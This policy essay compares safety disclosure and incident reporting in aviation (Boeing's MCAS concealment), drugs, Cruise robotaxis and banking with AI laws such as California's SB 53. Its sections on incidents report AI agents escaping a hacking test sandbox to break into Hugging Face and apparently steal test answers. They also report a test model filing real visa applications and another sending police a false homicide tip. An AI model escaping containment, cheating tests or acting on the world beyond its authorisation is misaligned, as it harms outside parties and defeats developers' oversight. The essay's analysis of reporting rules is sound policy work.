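Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

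Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a system that would operate only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing presented it as a modification of an existing feature called speed trim, which was technically accurate. But the House committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that if they stressed that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to call it an addition to speed trim when talking to outsiders. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA approved the plan.

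Training mattered commercially because Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Senior managers approved the change on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed the Aircraft Evaluation Group to ask whether Boeing could delete MCAS from the pilots' operating manual and training material. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

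The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it either. By November he had seen MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyer later maintained that the simulator was malfunctioning and that Forkner had not lied. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document.

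According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found in 2020 that other FAA staff, who were involved in flight tests, did know about the change. The certification engineers and the officials who set the level of pilot training said they did not. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed regulators of the wider operating range many times and had never hidden MCAS. Both accounts can be true, because Boeing gave the information to some FAA staff but not to those deciding what pilots should learn.

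Boeing also kept its own doubts from the FAA. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer who acted for the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. The House committee found that Boeing did not pass on the test result or the engineer's concern because no rule specifically required it to.

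On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots' manual did not mention the software, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines 12 days after the crash. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading activated it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

### What investigators concluded

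The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed faulty design, commercial pressure and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. It also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the industry it oversaw, and documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

The inspector general's audit was more restrained but more troubling for anyone who designs disclosure rules. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation scheme did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's draft review found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances".

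An international panel of aviation authorities, judging with hindsight, believed that candour would have made a difference. The House committee quotes the panel's view that FAA technical staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have required an issue paper. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

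### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. A Justice Department official quoted in NPR's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Over 737 Max Fraud* (2021) said Boeing's employees had chosen "the path of profit over candor". Boeing admitted the offence and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in return for a deferred prosecution. Most of that was compensation, with $1.77 billion going to airlines and $500 million to a fund for victims' families, according to AINonline's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, or about 0.24% of Boeing's 2018 revenue.

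PubKGroup reported that prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they attributed the concealment to particular individuals. Forkner was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement, according to Texas Lawbook. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. The Justice Department settled for a $1.1 billion non-prosecution agreement, arguing that a jury might spare Boeing any further punishment, Fortune (2025) reported. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025), but judges have very little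 power to refuse when prosecutors ask to drop a charge.

Some of the families then asked an appeals court to intervene, and it scheduled a hearing for February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. O'Connor had dismissed the case almost five years after Boeing admitted deceiving its regulator, and by then no court had convicted the company or any individual.

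### What manufacturers must now disclose

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers of large airliners must now give the FAA certain "safety critical information", even where it has delegated the checking to them. The list includes:

- the workings and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the pilots;
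- the same details for autopilots and automatic throttles;
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
- the formal safety assessments of these systems.

The company must also disclose any new information, or change in design or analysis, that would materially alter what it has already submitted. Pilots' manuals must describe any system that can act without a pilot's command. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

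These provisions would have covered the 2012 simulator result and the March 2016 redesign of MCAS, and would have prevented Boeing from removing MCAS from the manual. They don't create a general duty of candour, because a company can still keep quiet about a danger that isn't on the list. But with a list, engineers know what they have to report, and a company can't easily claim that it misunderstood.

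The Act also tried to make Boeing's representatives more independent. The FAA now approves them individually, and managers may not interfere with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities to retaliate against its representatives, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoff decisions. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to clarify procedures for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that approved removing MCAS from the manual.

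### AI developers write the standard as well

The FAA wrote the rules that Boeing's employees applied, and could take back any task it had delegated. A large frontier developer in California has more freedom. Under the state's SB 53, it writes its own safety framework, tests its own models and decides whether they pass. None of its employees acts on the state's behalf. The company must publish and follow the framework. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

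Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify", and they list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the questions California still has to settle. Detail is currently risky for the developer, because a company can break a promise to test for four named dangers but can hardly break a promise to take "appropriate measures".

Developers do sometimes reject their own models. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of a model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The company must have lost something by that decision. But OpenAI set the bar and judged the result itself, and it could have released the model without a regulator's approval.

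### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

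OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own staff's judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work.

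OpenAI may be right about what the framework's drafters meant, but its timing is harder to defend. A safety framework loses much of its value if the company settles what it means only when releasing the model, just as a drug trial's primary endpoint does if the company settles it only at the end of the trial.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation, which anyone can check against OpenAI's documents. In May the company had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The framework said that OpenAI would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6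 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It says the newer framework explains how its practices correspond to legal requirements. That answer may be adequate for cyberattacks, where the older framework covers similar ground. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but it would be odd not to say so.

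Outsiders can't tell whether any official has looked into this. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny an investigation. In August, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

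### When a changed model needs a new report

Boeing saved time and money by describing MCAS as a modification of an existing system. AI developers face the same temptation because they change their models constantly. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as one.

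The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. A developer can make a model more dangerous with a little extra training, or with no extra training by giving it new tools or letting it work for longer. Version numbers are a poor guide too, because the developer chooses them. OpenAI published separate system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June and the full release in July, but another developer might reasonably treat those as one model.

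The EU's Code of Practice uses a better test, because the duty to update a Model Report depends on whether the developer's reasoning still holds rather than on whether the model is considered new. This resembles the American rule for aircraft makers since 2020, which depends on whether a change would materially alter earlier submissions. Under the Code, the developer still makes the initial judgement.

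### Penalties, whistleblowers and outside reviewers

SB 53 has the same maximum penalty per violation as the aviation disclosure rules. But the FAA can also refuse to certify an aircraft, which matters far more to a manufacturer than a fine, and California has no such power over AI models. The EU's larger fines apply to "incomplete or misleading" answers as well as false ones. In the United States, lying to federal officials during a voluntary review could be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. None of these penalties applies to a developer that keeps quiet about something it had no duty to report.

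Larger fines would probably have a limited effect too. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, many times what any regulator would have fined it. A company that could foresee that loss would have had good reason to be candid. But the employees who decided how to describe MCAS in 2013 were thinking about training costs, and the engineers who had doubts about it did not report them to the FAA.

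This is why laws protect individuals who speak up. The Senate Commerce Committee began an inquiry in April 2019 after hearing from aviation whistleblowers. It found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after both crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The 2020 Act extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

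SB 53 protects a narrower group. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors or most other staff. Covered employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct in general, so the largest gap is in protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

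A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 involved communication with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models and a recipient that SB 53 does not mention. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages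 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and a researcher can mishandle them while acting from good motives. But outside reviewers depend on employees who feel free to tell them what is wrong, and SB 53 gives employees no protection for doing so.

Outside reviewers can still find a lot when a company gives them access. Later that month, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that its reviewers and others from the nonprofit Redwood Research had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring after being given deep access. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The company therefore decides whether to invite reviewers and on what terms.

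Boeing could not turn away the European aviation regulator's examiners, because it needed the regulator's approval before European airlines could fly the MAX again. The regulator carried out its own examination and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

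## Reporting incidents and near misses

On 28 October 2018, the night before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, the same Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. They landed safely and reported several warnings. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew had not mentioned the continuous stall warning or that they had cut the power, so mechanics did not know how serious the problem was before the aircraft took off again the next morning.

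The sensor had a defect, which is a fault in a product whether or not it has caused harm. The flight from Bali was a near miss, and the next flight was an accident.

Accidents are hard to hide, so governments can require companies to report them. US airlines must notify accident investigators immediately, and aircraft manufacturers must report certain serious defects to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they have occurred. Mandatory reporting works less well for near misses, because often only the people who made the mistake know about them. A pilot who strays to the wrong altitude and quickly corrects the error can usually stay silent without much risk. Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on voluntary reports and have to offer something in return.

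### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA flight 514 for its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately. They hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had recently begun inviting its crews to report such events without fear of punishment, so it heard about the near miss and warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

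The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. But pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead, because NASA understood aviation and had no power over pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding.

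Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts read each one and may phone the person who sent it. They then return the section of the form with the sender's name, stamped with the date. They remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA without saying who reported it.

The returned slip is valuable to a pilot who has broken a rule. If the FAA finds out about the violation some other way, it still records it but waives the fine or licence suspension, provided that:

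- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA also may not use the report itself as evidence for a penalty, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

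Under these limits, the FAA gives up only some punishments for honest mistakes and keeps its powers over reckless pilots. In return, NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million in total. NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who reported in confidence.

NASA warns researchers that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. A sudden rise in reports about one runway might mean that the runway has become more dangerous, or that local pilots have started talking about it. The system is much better at revealing that a kind of mistake exists, which is what TWA's pilots needed to know.

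### Drug reactions: a strict rule with little to work on

Once a drug is on sale in the United States, the manufacturer must tell the FDA within 15 days about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. A reaction is serious if, for example, it kills the patient, puts them in hospital or leaves them disabled. It is unexpected if the label doesn't list it.

The company needs only four facts to file: an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspected drug and a reaction. It must report even if it doubts that the drug was responsible. It must then investigate and pass on any new information within 15 days of learning it. Less urgent reactions go into periodic summaries, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and annually after that.

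The FDA receives about two million reports a year under the rule, but most reactions are never reported to it. American doctors have no general duty to report them, and companies can report only the reactions they hear about. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir in *Drug Safety* covered 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which compared the number of reports with the number of reactions that researchers had found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. The median was similar, at about 95%, in the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately.

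Companies report much more reliably than doctors, but not perfectly. In 2015 Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic examined 1.6 million of the urgent reports that companies had sent to the FDA since 2004. About 10% arrived after the deadline, and reports of patient deaths were more likely to be late.

Reports of even a small share of cases can reveal a rare and distinctive reaction, such as sudden liver failure in young patients. They are much less useful when a drug causes an illness that is already common. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack while taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the painkiller, and the clearest evidence against the drug came from clinical trials.

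### Cruise: a report that left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day and to update its report after 10 days. Both reports described the collision but did not mention the dragging. Cruise met several regulators on 3 October and played them a video of the crash. Lawyers the company later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings had planned to rely on the video to show what happened, and poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing the end. The lawyers also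 found that Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the first impact.

Cruise's written statements were largely accurate, but they left out that the car drove off with someone trapped underneath. A regulator who relied on them would have thought the car's fault was braking too late for a person who suddenly landed in the road, which is a very different problem.

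Cruise's fines were small. It paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the car's safety, and the suspension had more effect than the fines. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

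Cruise's regulators could eventually obtain the full video. But under California's incident provisions, an AI developer can file a short description, and officials have no power to demand the logs behind it. A developer that described an incident the way Cruise did might be breaking the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials would struggle to detect the violation.

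### What counts as an AI incident

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
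4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The first three require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, and its conditions are hard to meet.

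California's usual 15-day limit matches the one for drug reactions, while New York's and Illinois' laws will allow 72 hours. But these deadlines apply only if an event qualifies, which is much easier for a drug company to decide. It can check whether the patient went to hospital and whether the label lists the reaction, whereas an AI developer has to judge whether a model was being deceptive and what its behaviour implies about the risk of catastrophe.

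The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm. After learning that its model may have been involved, a signatory has:

- two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The first report can be brief. The signatory must then update it at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Office should eventually receive an account of the chain of events and its causes, including any related pattern of near misses. This is closer to the drug rule than to California's form.

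### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the company's agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI identified the agents as its own and said they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

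Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack.

The first condition is deception against the developer. The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with answers stolen from Hugging Face, which looks like cheating. But they may have been using any means available to complete the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. It's also hard to say what intent means for an AI agent.

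The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, so it probably doesn't help OpenAI. The company's test was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation, but that reading is broader than the statutory wording.

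Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities worsens its potential consequences. OpenAI could still have lost this argument, because California's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes harm on that scale from a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades its developer's control. The agents had done both, though with much smaller consequences.

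The law sets a 15-day deadline for reports, but lawyers could argue for months about whether an incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need a report before they can tell whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the law makes those conclusions a condition of reporting. The drug rule avoids this problem because the company reports first and investigates the cause afterwards.

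State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, told KQED that he still thought it was strong, but that the work was not finished because AI keeps changing so fast. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents, but it will anonymise and combine them.

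Even a report to the state would have left out most of what outsiders wanted to know. Arnold and Llerena list questions such as how long the attack went on before OpenAI noticed, how soon the company alerted Hugging Face, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. The New York Times later partly answered the last question when it reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier.

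Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that by mid-October, Google and Meta had also said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. Johnson adds that many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of such escapes over the summer.

### Twenty visa applications and a federal demand

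The next test case came on 8 October 2026, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted applications through the department's public visa website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, the department processed none of them, and nobody hacked its systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model submitted incomplete applications on the real site instead.

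In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months.

Neither episode clearly fits any of the four categories in state law. No one was hurt, and it would be hard to argue that an unfinished visa form increased the risk of mass death. But in both episodes a model acted on the outside world without instructions, and its developer didn't notice for weeks or months. A regulator would probably want to know about that even if each case was trivial.

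On 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, calling this "not optional". But as Curi and colleagues observe, the leaders did not say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident, and no general federal law requires such reports. Companies may have taken the demand seriously anyway, because in June the administration had used export controls against Anthropic within three days of a release.

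The task force's reaction could also discourage the next company from reporting. Anthropic had come forward itself, yet the public statement that followed referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and included a warning to every developer that officials would not tolerate delayed notification. A rival with a similar incident in its logs might reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to report it.

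### A better definition and an unfinished channel

A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. On 16 October, the federal standards agency NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator has set. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.) The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, that is not a control incident,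 though it may still be a cybersecurity incident.

The attack on Hugging Face and the visa applications both clearly fit this definition. A developer doesn't have to decide whether the model was deceptive or how close it came to causing a catastrophe. Unlike the state laws, the agencies also have a category for near misses, which they define as events that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

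The practices include notifying the government and affected parties, and sharing information publicly. Hoefer reports that they also call for companies to preserve evidence, identify root causes and write a report on what they have learned. None of this is compulsory, but California could change that for some developers. Its law lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt a regulation that accepts compliance with federal guidance in place of the state's own reporting rule, provided the guidance is at least substantially equivalent to that rule. A developer that chose this route would break California law if it then failed to follow the guidance.

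It is less clear who would handle the reports independently. NIST's AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is responsible for NIST's part of the work. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, described how officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Pilots trust NASA partly because it has nothing to gain from their confessions. An AI developer that sends an embarrassing report to a body close to the White House can't be as confident about how officials will use it, particularly if the company has quarrelled with the administration.

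The United States also has a 2022 law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours. The requirement takes effect only when the government completes the detailed rule, which was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The duty to report falls mainly on the victims of attacks, so the law would not fill the gap for a developer whose own model carried out the attack.

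### From threats to liability relief

The administration changed its approach in November. At a White House meeting on the 12th, task force officials recommended that federal agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They worried that existing policies discouraged companies from sharing information. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an unnamed official because the meeting was private.

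A written version appears to have followed on 7 December, when the White House sent agencies a memo. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, quotes its instruction that agencies "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cyber vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting. They must also take any lawful steps needed to encourage companies to share information voluntarily. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. A company that reports such an incident could avoid legal consequences but would still have to fix the problem.

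Hoefer had described the difficulty a week before the November meeting. A candid report might set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information would help a prosecutor or someone suing the company as much as it would help anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

The memo therefore has the same purpose as the immunity that pilots get, but so far its promise is much vaguer. A pilot can look up the conditions in advance and knows that a report within 10 days will count, while an AI developer has to wait for each agency to decide what it will forgive. It is also unclear how long the protection would last. Eastland says the limits on liability might apply for only 12 months, while Stan describes 12 months in which agencies are to encourage sharing. A company that reports in December 2026 may therefore not know whether an agency could use the report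 against it in 2028.

Pilots also know that the FAA can still punish deliberate violations, and that they cannot use the waiver again within five years of being found in violation. An AI scheme would need similar limits, or a developer could ignore known weaknesses in its test environments and avoid penalties by reporting each escape that resulted. Waiving penalties is also riskier for companies than for pilots, because a pilot is aboard the flight that goes wrong and has a strong personal reason to avoid the next mistake, whereas an AI company may profit from testing faster and less carefully.

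AI developers' incident reports may reach an official who can take legal action against them. Andrew Ferguson, a co-chair of the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which had raised the prospect of legal action against AI developers shortly after their September accord with the White House. Emil Michael, another co-chair, is designing the reporting process. The FAA handed its reports to NASA in 1976 so that people would not have to report to the agency that could penalize them.

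Federal agencies also can't waive claims that belong to others, so a White House memo does not stop a state attorney general from enforcing state law or Hugging Face from suing OpenAI. Congress could offer broader protection, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. But Stan reports that those protections lapsed in January, whereas Geller describes the expiry of a key law as still to come.

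### Too many reports or too few

If Congress or the states adopted the federal definition of a near miss and made reporting compulsory, officials might receive thousands of reports about agents that tried something odd and failed. Staff at a state emergency agency could easily miss the important ones. The paperwork would also leave developers less time to fix their systems.

In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there, including 85 on which they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to this information, which might have prevented the accident, but had not acted on the pattern.

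Underreporting is still a more serious danger for AI than overreporting. Officials can hire analysts to sort through too many reports, but they can't analyze reports they never receive. The state laws are also far from producing too many reports, since they arguably did not cover the year's best-known AI incident.

Developers could adopt a compromise based on the drug rules, reporting quickly when a model acts without instructions and affects someone outside the company, and putting less serious events in a regular summary. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar, letting companies send a brief notice while they deal with an incident and a fuller report afterwards, and combine and anonymise some reports. Under their proposal, companies would report information that is unexpected, that shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or that reveals a security failure. Officials could adjust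 this list as they learned which events mattered. NIST has not settled the details either. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists information sharing among the areas for future work.

A reporting duty can also give companies a reason not to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only to what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing a poor one. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident creates the same incentive. American drug makers must have written procedures for collecting and reviewing reports of side effects, so they can't avoid the 15-day rule by ignoring the reports they receive.

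AI developers may find this harder, because their agents produce far more activity than people can read. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. If those monitors miss an incident, the reporting deadline doesn't start. Anthropic took about two months to discover the false tip in Philadelphia, so even under a 24-hour reporting rule, the police would have heard nothing from the company before late September.

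## Standing examination of a company: bank supervision

Bank examiners can read a bank's internal records and question its staff at any time, even when nothing seems wrong. They therefore don't have to rely on incident reports, which can cover only what the company has noticed, or on applications, which cover only what the regulator thought to ask for in advance. No law in the United States or the EU subjects frontier AI developers to this kind of routine examination, though researchers have proposed it. In the autumn of 2026, officials on both sides of the Atlantic were trying to get similar information from OpenAI and Anthropic by other means.

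### How an examination works

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). By law, OCC examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Most banks have a full examination at least once a year, or every 18 months if they are small and healthy.

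Before a visit, the examiners send the bank a list of the documents they want. They read a sample of loan files to check, for instance, whether borrowers can afford the repayments, and they compare the board's minutes with what managers tell them. If an answer doesn't satisfy them, they ask for more. At the end they present their findings to the directors.

Supervisors examine the largest banks continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banking groups. Such a team reads its bank's internal risk reports, some of which arrive daily, and regularly meets the bank's managers.

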